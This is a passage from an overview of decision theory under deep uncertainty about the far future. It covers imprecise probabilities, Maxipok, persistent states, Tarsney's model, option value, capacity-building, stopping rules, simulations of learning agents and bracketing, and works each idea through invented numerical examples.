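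If DiGiovanni is right, impartial altruism gives no guidance, and neither does any other value system that depends on very distant consequences. He rejects the inference that nothing we do matters, since people can still have reasons to be honest or compassionate, and these can settle what to do. He also thinks his conclusion describes our present situation, which need not be permanent. With much more evidence and better theories, we might be able to compare some actions, though he expects this to be very hard.

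### A range in place of the 99

In the delay example, the first adviser adds zero to the foreseeable advantage of 99. Suppose instead that the government thinks there is a 10% chance that its choice will matter greatly in a way nobody has thought of. If it does, delay might be better or worse than going ahead by up to 5,000 on average, and the evidence does not favour any figure in that range. The unforeseeable effects may then add anything from −500 to +500 to the difference in expected value.

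- At one end of the range, the total is 99 − 500 = −401.
- At the other end, it is 99 + 500 = 599.

Delay is better on some admissible assignments and worse on others, so there is no verdict.

The figures of −500 and +500 are expected values, not outcomes. The government cannot justify giving a gain of 500 and a loss of 500 equal probability. If it knew that a fair coin would decide between them, the expected contribution would be exactly zero and delay would be better by 99. Both advisers know equally little about how history will go. Their disagreement with someone who thinks the comparison is open is about whether that ignorance supports a precise probability.

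The range does not support the second adviser either, who let the loss of 1 to people now alive decide the matter. If the comparison is open, the far future contributes an amount that nobody can determine, and a loss of 1 is no more decisive than a gain of 100. On balance, the government has no impartial reason to delay or to go ahead. It might still choose on other moral grounds, for example because it has promised its citizens the benefits of the technology.

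Whether this view gives a verdict depends on the size of the range. A flourishing future is worth 10,000, so a contribution of 500 is equivalent to a change of five percentage points in the risk of catastrophe. If the government could show that the unforeseeable effects contribute less than 99 in either direction, or just under one percentage point of risk, delay would be better on every assignment. The same would be true with the wider range if delay lowered the risk by more than 5.01 percentage points, because its foreseeable advantage would then exceed 500.

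## The view that preventing irreversible catastrophe is a foreseeable gain

Some philosophers think a few strategies have foreseeable advantages large enough to outweigh their unknown effects. They accept that the effects of most choices become unpredictable within a century or two. But extinction is permanent, and a lock-in (an event after which some feature of the world becomes very hard to change) may be too. Reducing the chance of such a catastrophe therefore affects everything that would have come after it.

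Nick Bostrom proposed this as a rule of thumb, which he called Maxipok, in "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority" (2013). It says that people acting for the good of everyone should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. In the delay example, a government following Maxipok only has to compare 91% with 90%. It can ignore the loss of 1, and it doesn't need to know how good a flourishing future would be. "Astronomical Waste" (2003), also by Bostrom, had already given a reason for ignoring such losses. The resources of space will last for billions of years, so a long delay in using them wastes only a small share of what they could support. He calculated that, for a utilitarian, lowering existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years.

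Maxipok gives planners an aim. It doesn't help someone who doubts that anyone knows which policies make an OK outcome more likely.

### States that persist once entered

The expected difference between two options might shrink over time, until the far future hardly matters to the choice. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, call this the washing-out hypothesis. They think it is true of some decisions but describe a kind of situation in which it is false.

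A persistent state, in their sense, is a condition the world can be expected to stay in for an extremely long time once it gets there. Suppose there are two such states, one much better than the other. The world is in neither yet but may soon settle into one of them, and something we do now changes the chance that it will be the better one. The effect of our action then lasts as long as the state does.

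Human extinction is their clearest example, since a species that has died out is very unlikely to evolve again. They argue that humanity's survival is persistent too, because a species that gets through its present dangers may last for a very long time. Their other example is a ruler who hands power to an artificial intelligence that never dies and enforces the ruler's goals. A large population may exist whether or not this happens, but it would affect how well those people live.

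To show that such opportunities exist, Greaves and MacAskill estimate how many future lives various projects add for every $100 spent. These estimates depend on how many people would otherwise live in the future, so they use three population figures, the smallest of which assumes that humanity never leaves Earth. For comparison, $100 spent on bed nets saves about 0.025 lives in the near future.

| Project | 10<sup>24</sup> future lives | 10<sup>18</sup> future lives | 10<sup>14</sup> future lives |
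|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's asteroid survey up to 2012 | 500 million | 500 | 0.05 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |

On the smallest estimate of the future's size, neither of the projects still to be done beats bed nets. Greaves and MacAskill estimate a much higher figure for work on AI safety, but they say no hard quantitative evidence supports it.

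Greaves and MacAskill assume that an asteroid ten kilometres across would have a 1% chance of wiping out humanity, and that advance warning would lower this risk by a twentieth. Both numbers are guesses and could be badly wrong. It is much harder to believe that warning would make extinction more likely, and the symmetry argument is about whether warning raises or lowers the risk, not by how much. Greaves and MacAskill agree that the effects of altered births cancel in expectation, but they think it too pessimistic to say that a project designed to reduce a risk is as likely to backfire as to succeed. They say this about AI safety, where people can reasonably dispute it. It is hard to deny for asteroids, because astronomers can calculate orbits centuries ahead.

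### Tarsney's model

The value of lowering a risk depends on whether the difference lasts. Tarsney (2022), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, models this question using strategies that try to put the world into a better state and keep it there. Their value depends on how much better the state is, how far we can raise its probability, how long it would last, and how long the alternative would have lasted without our intervention.

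Tarsney's example is a choice between two ways of spending $1 million. Public health programmes in poor countries would produce about 10,000 years of healthy life, which he treats as one unit of value. The other option is to reduce existential risk, perhaps through research on pandemics. The aim is for an intelligent civilisation to exist in our part of the universe, and Tarsney counts only benefits that come more than 1,000 years from now.

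The first step is to estimate *d*, the amount by which the money raises the probability that humanity survives those 1,000 years. Tarsney supposes that if all of humanity worked on nothing else for the whole period, it could raise the probability by at least one percentage point. A million dollars buys about 20,000 of the 10<sup>16</sup> hours that people will work in that time, or two trillionths of the total, so *d* is two trillionths of one percentage point, or 2 × 10<sup>−14</sup>. He thinks this is far too low, and one published estimate he cites implies 10<sup>−7</sup>.

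The next factor is the rate at which later events undo the difference. A later catastrophe may destroy humanity even if it survives the first 1,000 years, and if it doesn't survive them, another species may build a civilisation on Earth or a civilisation may arrive from elsewhere. After any such event, it no longer matters whether humanity got through the first 1,000 years. If *r* is the average number of these events per year, the probability that none has happened by year *t* is *e*<sup>−*rt*</sup>, which shrinks the value of later years in the same way as a discount rate.

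The last step is to multiply by the value of each year and add up the years. If humanity stays on Earth and does about as well as it does now, Tarsney puts each year at 600,000 units. Ignoring the date at which the Earth becomes uninhabitable, the expected value is

*d* × 600,000 ÷ *r* = 0.000000012 ÷ *r*

This is greater than 1, the value of the public health programmes, only if *r* is below 0.000000012. Events that undo the difference would have to happen less than once in about 83 million years.

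Tarsney's other version of the model is far more favourable to reducing existential risk. It assumes that humanity spreads through space at a tenth of the speed of light and that each star supports 300 million people on average. The number of settled stars grows with the cube of time, so a difference that lasts ten times as long can be worth about ten thousand times as much. Reducing existential risk then has the higher expected value if *r* is below 0.000135, or one event in about 7,400 years.

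| Events per year that undo the difference (*r*) | Expected value if humanity stays on Earth | Expected value if humanity settles space |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.012 | 47 million |

Nobody knows *r*, and Tarsney thinks we shouldn't settle on one value. He argues that we should assign a probability of at least 1 in 1,000 to space settlement and, if that happens, at least 1 in 1,000 to *r* being one in a million or lower. Multiplying these minimums gives one in a million, and a millionth of 47 million is 47. So on expected value, reducing existential risk beats public health by a wide margin. But almost all of the 47 comes from a scenario that he allows may have a probability of only one in a million, and even then the money has only a tiny chance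 of making a difference. He regards this as a reason for unease. The result depends much less on small probabilities for someone who starts with a higher *d* and thinks that a stable, spacefaring civilisation is likely.

The same reasoning applies to the delay example. Suppose the 10,000 represents one unit a year for 10,000 years. If events that undo the difference occur about once every 1,000 years, the expected value of avoiding the catastrophe falls to about 1,000. Delay then gains 10 instead of 100, which is still more than the 1 it loses. Such events would have to occur about once a century to eliminate the advantage.

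Tarsney tests whether a difference lasts, but he assumes that the planner knows its direction. His *d* corresponds to *p* − *q* in Greaves's derivation, and he takes it to be positive. He also assumes the intervention has one effect and sets harmful side effects aside. If research on pathogens were as likely to cause extinction as to prevent it, *d* would be zero, and so would every figure in the table.

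### Recognising a catastrophe

Planners who follow Maxipok have to agree on what counts as a catastrophe, but they don't have to agree on what an ideal society would be like. Karl Popper argued in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) that political reformers should likewise find and fight the worst evils instead of working towards an ideal. People who want very different societies can agree that famine is bad, and they can see fairly soon whether a remedy works. A plan for an ideal society takes so long to carry out that ideals may change along the way, and its supporters are tempted to use force against people who want something else.

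Hans Jonas applied a similar idea to technology in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). He held that we recognise what is bad much more easily than what is good, and that we often learn what we value by imagining its loss. When forecasts about a powerful technology conflict, he wanted planners to give priority to the bad one. He thought people may gamble with their own possessions, but that nobody may risk humanity's existence to improve its condition.

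Jonas's rule favours delay if the technology is the only threat to humanity. But the hypothetical government still faces a 9% risk if it delays, and someone can always describe a rival state that would develop the technology less carefully. When both options could end in catastrophe, the government still has to ask which catastrophe is more likely. Popper's advice also loses one of its advantages here, because reformers can learn from a failed famine policy but nobody will learn from a failure to prevent extinction.

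People can also recognise a disaster without knowing what would have prevented it. In 1348, Europeans could see that the plague was a catastrophe without a theory of the good society, and even though they did not understand its cause, which the medical faculty in Paris thought was a conjunction of planets.

Popper himself doubted that anyone could foresee the course of history. *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025) summarises his argument that history depends heavily on the growth of knowledge, and that we cannot predict what we will come to know, because we would then know it already. This is a serious problem for forecasting the dangers of technologies that nobody has invented, but less of a problem for predicting the orbit of an asteroid.

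### A very good future as a narrow target

A planner who prevents every recognisable catastrophe may still end up with a mediocre future. MacAskill makes this case in "Better Futures", a series of essays that the research organisation Forethought published in 2025. "No Easy Eutopia", which he wrote with Fin Moorhouse for the series, argues that a very good future is a narrow target. A society that looks wonderful to us might make a single moral mistake, for example in how it treats digital minds, and lose most of the value it could have had.

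Suppose the best future the government could hope for has a value of 10,000, but a surviving humanity would on average achieve only a tenth of that. Lowering the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point would then be worth 10, while raising the average from one tenth to two tenths would be worth 900.

Those who put survival first often answer that the effects of trying to improve the quality of the future will fade, whereas extinction is permanent. MacAskill replies in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) that societies have kept changing partly because rulers die and cannot control what their successors value, and that technology could remove both limits. A government might entrust its constitution to an AI system, keep copies in many places, and use the original to check that later versions still have the same goals. Societies could therefore settle into a lasting state even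 after a long period of unpredictable change.

MacAskill also thinks extinction is less of a special case than it seems. He thinks that if humanity died out but most other mammals survived, there is a more than 50% chance that another species would eventually build a civilisation. Even if none did, he thinks there is about an even chance that aliens would one day settle our part of the universe. If these civilisations would be as good as ours, preventing human extinction might be worth 75% less than it first appears. In the delay example, that would reduce the gain from 100 to 25 if the catastrophe is extinction.

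Maxipok can even give the wrong answer when quality varies. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes a world in which small terrorist groups could use biological weapons to kill everyone. A strong world government would lower the risk of extinction from 1% to 0%, but it would also lock in more authoritarian rule and make the future 5% worse for as long as it lasts. With a good future worth 10,000, the choice looks like this:

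- Without the world government: 0.99 × 10,000 = 9,900
- With the world government: 1.00 × 9,500 = 9,500

The lower risk adds 100 and the lower quality subtracts 500. A planner following maxipok would count only the gain from lower risk, and so would choose the worse option. The delay example has the same weakness. If a delay made the surviving future just 1.1% worse, perhaps because emergency controls became permanent, the delay's advantage of 99 would disappear.

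Bostrom argues in defence that likely futures may divide fairly sharply into very good ones and very bad ones, since a sufficiently good civilisation might keep improving until it was close to the best possible. *Against Maxipok* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) disputes this. For example, groups with different values may divide the resources of space, and the result would be good in some places and poor in others. MacAskill and Assadi therefore want long-term planners to work on a wider set of problems, including the design of institutions that may become permanent.

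This adds opportunities to the case for shaping the long term, but they are harder to judge than catastrophes. We know the future in the world government example will be 5% worse only because that is part of the example. A real planner would have to compare political systems over thousands of years, which is much closer to the kind of judgment Popper and Jonas distrusted. MacAskill can reply that his opponents make such judgments too. Anyone who thinks it would be bad for AI systems to replace humanity and build their own civilisation has already compared the quality of two distant futures.

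### If the future may be bad

The delay example assumes that a future without a catastrophe would be good, but *Axiological Cluelessness* gives reasons to doubt this. Forecasts of economies and populations become unreliable within decades, and the far future extends over millions of years. If we have no idea whether it will contain more good than bad, the principle of indifference makes the two equally likely. The expected value of survival is then zero, and preventing extinction is worth only about as much as saving the people it would kill. If the government valued those lives at 50, reducing the risk by one percentage point would be worth 0.5, so a delay that loses 1 would not be worthwhile.

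Tarsney considers a related worry, that civilisations might drift between good and bad states so that their expected value is close to zero. He answers that it would be an improbable coincidence for the good and bad parts to match almost exactly. But ignorance can produce an exact balance without any coincidence, as it did with the two sealed envelopes. Tarsney needs some evidence that good futures are more likely than bad ones, or that they would add more value than bad ones would take away.

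There is some reason to expect the future to go well if catastrophe is prevented. Most people try to make their own lives go well, and hardly anyone wants misery for its own sake. Forethought expects that some future people will try to produce as much good as possible, and that far fewer will try to produce as much bad as possible. But people can cause great suffering without wanting to, as they do to farm animals.

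Even a slightly higher chance of a good future than a bad one can make preventing extinction worthwhile. Suppose that if humanity survives, it has a 51% chance of a future worth 10,000 and a 49% chance of one worth −10,000. Survival then has an expected value of 200. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth 2, and delay is better by 1. But if the bad future is worth −12,000, survival has an expected value of −780, and lowering the risk of extinction makes the expected outcome worse.

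So the result depends on how we weigh very bad futures against very good ones, which is partly a moral question. The 2026 paper discusses the view that there is a limit to how good a future can be but no limit to how bad. On this view, if a happy society on Earth already comes close to the upper limit, survival is bad in expectation even if the chance of the worst future that the resources of space allow is only about 1 in 10<sup>22</sup>. The paper treats this as a difficulty for the view, but someone who finds the view plausible could just as well take it as an argument against giving priority to survival.

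Greaves and MacAskill reply that even if the future will be bad on the whole, it is worth making it less bad. A planner can try to prevent the worst lock-ins without taking a view on whether extinction would be bad. But this requires knowing what would improve a future civilisation, which is harder than knowing what would destroy it.

This objection is weaker against Bostrom's rule, Maxipok, than against a rule of maximising survival, because Bostrom also counts an endless tyranny as an existential catastrophe. But Maxipok treats all existential catastrophes alike. A policy that replaced a 1% risk of extinction with a 1% risk of endless torture would leave the probability of an OK outcome unchanged.

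### Precaution without a limit

In *The Black Hole Challenge*, the ethicist Munthe (2019) objects that the argument for preventing catastrophe has no stopping point. Planners facing a possible danger must decide whether to act on what they know or spend more time and money finding out. With ordinary dangers, further investigation eventually stops being worthwhile. If the danger is the end of everything valuable, it always seems worth investigating further. Each imaginable catastrophe is then like a black hole that swallows every resource, including money for clean water or for preventing antibiotic resistance.

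Munthe compares this with Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of eternal torment is a good enough reason to practise a religion. He asks why people who worry about remote risks of extinction don't all go to mass. Olle Häggström, who writes about existential risk, gave three answers, and Munthe rejects all of them:

- Religions make incompatible demands, so the wager supports none of them. Munthe says that there are just as many imaginable catastrophes, which also call for different actions.
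- The evidence for eternal torment is much worse than the evidence for existential risks. Munthe thinks that any cut-off would be arbitrary, and that it goes against the reason for worrying about improbable catastrophes in the first place.
- People concerned about existential risk only want a moderate amount of investigation. Munthe asks what justifies the moderation if the stakes are so high.

The symmetry argument can support Häggström's first two answers. A story in which attending mass saves you from torment has a counterpart in which a jealous god torments you for attending, and a planner with no evidence for either can treat them as cancelling out. There is no equally plausible story in which looking for asteroids makes one hit the Earth. The argument therefore lets planners set aside dangers that the evidence doesn't link to either option, however bad, but not improbable dangers that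 the evidence does link to one. It doesn't settle how long planners should keep looking for evidence, which is the part of Munthe's challenge that remains.

Some investigations do end, however. By 2012 NASA's survey had cost $71 million and tracked more than 90% of the asteroids near Earth at least a kilometre across. According to the estimates Greaves and MacAskill use, finding nearly all the remaining asteroids larger than ten kilometres would cost at most another $1.2 billion.

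Expected value also limits the delay. If each further year of delay reduces value by 1 unit, the government should stop waiting when another year would lower the risk by less than 0.01 percentage points. This threshold falls as the stakes rise. If a flourishing future were worth a trillion units instead of 10,000, a reduction of one ten-billionth of a percentage point would justify another year, but nobody could tell whether such a small change was a reduction.

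Munthe suggests two solutions. Suppose a government can introduce a technology immediately, ban it permanently, or investigate it to varying degrees first. If one of these options is good enough, it becomes much harder to justify taking more precaution than that option requires. Munthe thinks the standard for "good enough" would have to be absolute, because one that depended on the stakes would lead back to the black hole, but he does not know what that standard is.

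Munthe is slightly more confident in a practical solution, setting end points in advance. People are reluctant to begin a task that has no limit, and once they have begun a large project, they keep finding reasons to continue. A government could decide at the outset to investigate for five years and then choose based on whatever it has learned. The five-year limit would be partly arbitrary, but he accepts that in order to get people to take such risks seriously at all.

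### Badness, duration and foresight

People who give priority to preventing catastrophe often run together three different asymmetries:

- **How bad outcomes are.** A catastrophe may be much worse than an ordinary failure, and extreme suffering may be worse than extreme happiness is good.
- **How long outcomes last.** Extinction is permanent, while a society that flourishes can still collapse later.
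- **How well we can foresee causes.** We may know more about what prevents a particular catastrophe than about what leads to a flourishing society.

In Greaves's formula, (*p* − *q*) × [V(E1) − V(E2)], a worse or longer catastrophe makes the difference in value larger, but the symmetry argument is about *p* − *q*. If the second adviser is right that *p* − *q* is zero for the catastrophe, the product is zero however terrible or permanent the catastrophe would be, so answering her requires evidence about causes.

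Larger stakes also would not persuade someone who thinks the comparison is open. If the flourishing future were worth 1,000,000 instead of 10,000, the foreseeable gain from delay would rise from 100 to 10,000. But the unknown effects could also help or harm that larger future, so their range would grow from 500 to 50,000 in either direction. The planner would still be comparing a foreseeable change in risk of one percentage point with unknown changes of up to five.

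Planners therefore need a larger change in probability or a narrower range of side effects for the advantage to outweigh the unknowns. The asteroid survey changes the risk of extinction only slightly, but there are few obvious ways that telescopes could endanger civilisation. A national delay affects industries, laws and rival states, and most of Friederich's examples of efforts that backfire involve policies of that kind.

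## The view that planners should keep options open and learn

A planner who cannot tell whether a policy's side effects outweigh its benefits may not have to decide yet. Some economists and philosophers advise such planners to delay actions they cannot undo and use the time to learn more.

This advice can help even when symmetry gives a planner no reason to prefer one option over another. Suppose one of two sealed envelopes holds £1,000 and the other is empty, and you have no idea which is which. You would get £500 on average by picking one at random, but the full £1,000 if you could look inside before choosing.

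### Irreversible choices in economics

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, developed this idea for decisions about wild land. A government can let developers build in a valley now or later, but nobody can restore the valley afterwards. If the government preserves the valley for now, it can decide whether to allow building after learning more about how much people value wilderness. Preservation therefore has an extra value, which a planner misses by comparing only today's estimates. The argument doesn't assume that anyone dislikes risk, so it applies even to a planner who cares only about expected value. Claude Henry reached a similar conclusion in the same year. Economists later found a comparable value in postponing business investments, and Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*,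 examined how the two ideas are related.

The OECD calls this extra value quasi-option value, meaning the value of the information that a planner gains by delaying an irreversible commitment. It arises only if the planner is uncertain and can learn more by waiting. *Information and the concept of option value* shows that it can never exceed the value of information in the decision as a whole. Some of the paper's conclusions change when planners can choose how much to develop, as a government can if it tries out a technology in one region first.

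The OECD also notes that the costs of a policy can be irreversible. A fishing fleet has little use except for fishing, so a government that pays for one cannot easily get its money back. In the valley example, only building is irreversible, but when every option closes something off, the planner has to compare the losses.

### An invented choice in two stages

In the earlier delay example, waiting lowered the risk of catastrophe by assumption. Now suppose that the government can use the delay to test the technology. If it releases the technology now, there is a 90% chance of a future worth 10,000 and a 10% chance of a catastrophe worth 0. If it waits, tests will expose half of the dangerous cases, and the government will then switch to a safer fallback worth 8,000.

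- Release now: 0.90 × 10,000 = 9,000
- Wait and test: 0.90 × 10,000 + 0.05 × 8,000 = 9,400

Waiting is better by 400, so the government should wait unless waiting has other drawbacks that outweigh this gain. The whole gain comes from cases in which the tests change what the government does. If the government had no fallback, or would release the technology regardless of the results, the gain would be zero. False alarms also reduce the gain, because the government gives up 2,000 whenever it abandons a safe technology. If about 22% of safe technologies failed the tests, the gain would disappear.

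Waiting may also be dangerous. A rival could release a worse version of the technology, or a war could break out during the tests. If there is a 5% chance of losing everything in the meantime, waiting is worth 0.95 × 9,400 = 8,930, so the government should release the technology now.

| Chance of losing everything while waiting | Value of waiting | Better option |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9,400 | Wait |
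| 2% | 9,212 | Wait |
| 4% | 9,024 | Wait |
| 5% | 8,930 | Release now |
| 10% | 8,460 | Release now |

The verdict changes when the chance is about 4.3%, so a planner who can say only that it is between 2% and 10% still can't reach a verdict.

The argument for waiting holds only if one option is more reversible than the other. Suppose the government could release the technology now, notice the danger in half of the dangerous cases and switch to the fallback in time. Releasing it would then also be worth 9,400, and waiting would gain nothing. Delay can also remove options, since rivals who would sign a treaty this year may refuse in five years, when one of them is ahead.

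### Building capacity for later decisions

Waiting helps only if someone uses the time well. Greaves and MacAskill suggest that people who don't know how to improve the far future could pay for research into the question, or save their money until someone has a better answer. Nick Bostrom and the writer Brian Tomasik have given similar advice, and others want to help institutions make wiser decisions. DiGiovanni calls such strategies capacity-building. They aim to give more influence to future people who share the planner's values, in the hope that they will know of possibilities the planner hasn't thought of.

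DiGiovanni doubts that we can tell whether capacity-building does more good than harm. Some forms of it are ambitious, such as starting a movement or gaining influence over a government. The successors may misuse the power they inherit, or their values may change. The effort also has side effects. For example, helping the United States win a race to build advanced AI might strengthen liberal democracy but also make humans more likely to lose control of AI.

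DiGiovanni also has doubts about saving and research. If you save money for a better opportunity, other people may copy you and leave an urgent project without funds. If you study which projects are robust, your research may lead you to one that is worse than what you would otherwise have done. He admits that these worries can look like nitpicking, but he thinks that is because we give too much weight to the effects we intend.

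He also has a more technical objection, which an invented case can illustrate. Suppose that without further thought, you will one day attempt a bold project whose expected value is between −600 and 500, depending on which probabilities you assign. If you think carefully first, you will choose a modest project worth between 10 and 50. Although the modest project is better than doing nothing on every assignment of probabilities, the bold project is better than the modest one on some. Under the maximality rule, you therefore have no overall impartial reason to think first.

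Many people will find this conclusion harder to believe than the rule that leads to it. In August 2026, a commenter on the EA Forum argued that it would be strange if even trying to become less clueless were no better justified than acting at random. Learning works in much the same way in many fields, and the commenter saw no reason for it to fail when the goal is the good of everyone.

The commenter conceded that information can make imprecise probabilities less precise. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin out of your sight, and you know nothing about whether some unrelated claim is true. A friend who knows both facts tells you only that either the coin landed heads and the claim is true, or it landed tails and the claim is false. Heads is now as likely as the claim is to be true, which could be anything from 0 to 1. Before the message, a bet that won £2 on heads and lost £1 on tails was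 clearly worth taking. Afterwards it is no longer clearly worth taking, so someone with imprecise probabilities might pay not to hear the message. But this is a special case, and it hardly shows that research in general is as likely to mislead as to help.

Another reply is to replace the maximality rule. Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, report that Magnus Vinding shared second place in a competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument. In his essay, Vinding allows one option to be better than another to some degree, even if it is not better on every assignment. One of his formulas compares the midpoints of the ranges, −50 for the bold project and 30 for the modest one, so it favours thinking first. He recommends research and saving flexible resources. Jesse Clifton, one of the judges, objected that the ends of real ranges are too vague to support even the claim that one option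 is better to some degree. In this example, moving the bold project's range up by 100 would reverse the result.

DiGiovanni grants that someone could accept most of his argument and still think saving resources is justified. He says that person should save instead of supporting more popular projects that depend on arbitrary judgments.

### When to stop thinking

Planners who decide to think first also need to know when they have thought enough. Ben West (2026), in *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, proposes a way to tell. He treats unawareness as a lack of time to work out the implications of what we already know. For example, you may know that people who give up beef eat more meat from smaller animals, and that smaller animals spend more days in factory farms for each calorie they provide. But you may never have inferred from these facts that a campaign against beef could increase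 suffering.

Let *v* be the planner's current estimate of how much better one option is than another. West assumes that the planner cannot predict whether further thought will raise or lower *v*, because a planner who could predict this should already have changed the estimate. Let *R* be the expected squared distance between *v* and the estimate that unlimited reflection would produce. A standard result in probability theory, Cantelli's inequality, then limits the chance that reflection will reverse the ranking:

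chance of reversal ≤ 1 ÷ (1 + *v*² ÷ *R*)

In the delay example, *v* is 99. The table shows how the limit depends on the typical size of the remaining revision, √*R*.

| Typical remaining revision | Upper limit on the chance of reversal |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 33 | 10% |
| 99 | 50% |
| 500 | 96% |

Planners can estimate *R* from how much their earlier reflection changed *v*, and stop reflecting when the limit is low enough. The chess program Stockfish similarly searches for longer if the move it ranks best has changed recently, and plays that move once it has stayed the same for a while.

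This works only if the revisions get smaller. West expects them to, because people usually begin with whatever seems most important. Someone comparing two research projects will ask which is more useful long before asking which one their friend Bob thinks is cooler. West admits that Bob might become an influential politician, in which case his opinion could turn out to matter most. West's limit therefore applies to the chance that planners will change their minds by thinking harder about what they already know, and they may still be badly wrong about the world.

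Pedro Afonso objected in a comment that chess programs can trust their rules of thumb because they have learned from many games, whereas nobody has practised shaping the far future. West replied that the inequality holds regardless, but he agreed that some scepticism about estimates of *R* is reasonable. The model also needs a single number for *v*, so it can help a planner who believes the figure of 99 but worries about having missed something, but not one who thinks the total could be anything from −401 to 599.

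### Simulated agents that learn by acting

Planners cannot learn some things by waiting or thinking. *The Learning Trap* (dan.pandori, 2026) uses simulations to test what happens to clueless agents that can learn from experience. The AI model Claude Fable 5 wrote the essay and the code, and dan.pandori, a software engineer, reproduced the results.

In the main simulation, an agent can choose among ten projects and a safe option worth 0. About half of the projects are harmful, and the agent doesn't know their true values. Each time it tries a project, it gets a rough indication of that project's value. The table shows the average total over 300 runs of 500 steps each.

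| Agent | How it chooses | Average total |
|---|---|---|
| Precise | Starts with exact probabilities and updates them | 661 |
| Free-choosing | Picks at random among options that no other option clearly beats | 670 |
| Cautious | Tries a project only if it is clearly better than the safe option | 0 |
| Random | Picks any project | About 0 |

The free-choosing and cautious agents started with the same imprecise probabilities. The cautious agent did not try a project in any of the 300 runs. Without experience, its range for every project stayed wide, so no project looked clearly better than the safe option. The free-choosing agent began with eleven options it could not rank and ended with one.

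In another simulation, the agent makes only one choice and never learns the result. Over 200,000 trials, following a best guess earned 0.001 on average, the same as tossing a coin. The essay concedes that DiGiovanni is right about choices of this kind.

In the final model, an agent chooses between a familiar activity and an unfamiliar one. The familiar activity yields 1 per step. The unfamiliar one yields 2 per step with probability *p*. Otherwise, it does 50 units of harm on the first step and the agent goes back to the familiar activity. Over *T* steps, exploring yields a total of 2*T* if it goes well and *T* − 51 if it goes badly, compared with *T* for staying put. Exploring therefore has the higher expected value when *p* is greater than 51 ÷ (*T* + 51). This threshold is 84% for 10 steps, 34% for 100 and 9% for 500. An agent that knows only that *p* is between 15% and 90% should still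 explore if it has 500 steps, because exploring is better at every value in that range.

DiGiovanni replied that he had never recommended inaction, since his argument does not favour doing nothing either. He also said that the model requires planners to discover all the considerations that determine whether an action does more good than harm, which is much harder than discovering some new ones. He added that planners don't know how long they have, and the model's figures support this objection. If *p* may be as low as 15%, exploring is better throughout the range only if the agent has more than 289 steps, so an agent that might have anything from 250 to 500 steps can't conclude whether to explore. dan.pandori answered that their disagreement is factual, about how clueless we are and how hard it is to become less so.

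The main simulation is also hard to apply to long-term planning because no project in it can end the run. If one of the ten projects caused extinction, the free-choosing agent would have about a 60% chance of trying it within ten steps, assuming it had not ruled out any projects by then. The simulation supports trial and error when the agent can survive its mistakes. A government might get some of the same benefit by trying a technology on a small scale, if a small trial cannot cause the catastrophe.

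### Whether survival keeps options open

Because extinction is irreversible, Arrow and Fisher's reasoning seems to favour survival even if we doubt that the future will be good. If humanity survives, later generations can learn more and change course.

In the earlier case, survival has an expected value of −780, because a 49% chance of a future worth −12,000 outweighs a 51% chance of one worth 10,000. If later generations notice that their society is going badly, they may be able to stop it. Survival has a positive expected value if they turn more than about 13% of the bad futures into futures worth 0.

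Whether future people will fix what is wrong with their society depends on whether they are able and willing to. A lock-in could leave them unable to change it. Even if they can change it, they may see nothing wrong with it, as many people today see nothing wrong with factory farming.

Both conditions are least likely to hold in the futures that most need correcting. Suppose half of all possible future societies would correct a terrible mistake, and such societies are equally common among good and bad futures. Survival would then be worth 2,160. But a future may well be bad because nobody in it could or would correct the mistake. If later generations corrected only 5% of the bad futures, survival would be worth −486. DiGiovanni similarly argues that building capacity won't let our successors repair our mistakes if the damage is irreversible by the time they understand it, or if the people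 who gain power don't share our values.

Someone who values survival because it keeps options open also has a reason to protect people's ability to change their institutions. An emergency government that could never be removed would leave people unable to correct its mistakes, even if it prevented extinction.

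## The view that planners should set aside what they cannot judge

Sometimes a government has to choose before it has learned enough to tell which option is better. It can then set aside the effects it cannot judge and decide by the rest. Kollin and colleagues call this bracketing and have developed it into a precise rule.

A planner who brackets an effect sets it aside without claiming that its expected value is zero. In the choice between bed nets and wishes, nets were worth anything from −70 to 20 to future people, while wishes were worth 5. To think the unknown effects cancel, a planner would have to believe that nets are also worth exactly 5 to future people. A planner who brackets accepts the whole range and concludes only that the effects on future people give no usable reason to prefer either charity.

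Bracketing also differs from giving benefits less weight for being far in the future. Kollin and colleagues reject that practice and point out that an early effect can be harder to judge than a later one.

### Bottom-up and top-down bracketing

Kollin and colleagues divide an option's effects by beneficiary, meaning anyone the choice could make better or worse off. The comparison between two options is clear for a beneficiary if one is at least as good for them on every probability assignment the planner allows.

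In bottom-up bracketing, the planner considers each beneficiary separately, drops those for whom the comparison is unclear, and then adds up the effects on the rest.

In top-down bracketing, the planner looks for groups for which the options can be clearly compared overall, and keeps each group that could not be made larger without making the comparison unclear. One option ranks above another if it is at least as good for all of these groups and better for at least one. If an option is better for some of these groups and worse for others, neither option ranks above the other.

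Both versions favour nets over wishes. In the bottom-up version, the donor drops future people and compares the two children, for whom nets are better by 10 to 1. In the top-down version, the largest clear group is the same two children, because adding future people makes any group unclear.

The versions of this view have different implications in the following invented case, which uses numbers from Kollin and colleagues. An aid agency must choose between two plans that affect three people. The results depend on whether a river floods. The agency has no idea how likely a flood is, so it allows every probability from 0 to 1.

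| Plan and outcome | Ann | Ben | Cath | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A, flood | 1 | 10 | 0 | 11 |
| Plan A, no flood | 1 | 0 | 10 | 11 |
| Plan B, flood | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Plan B, no flood | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

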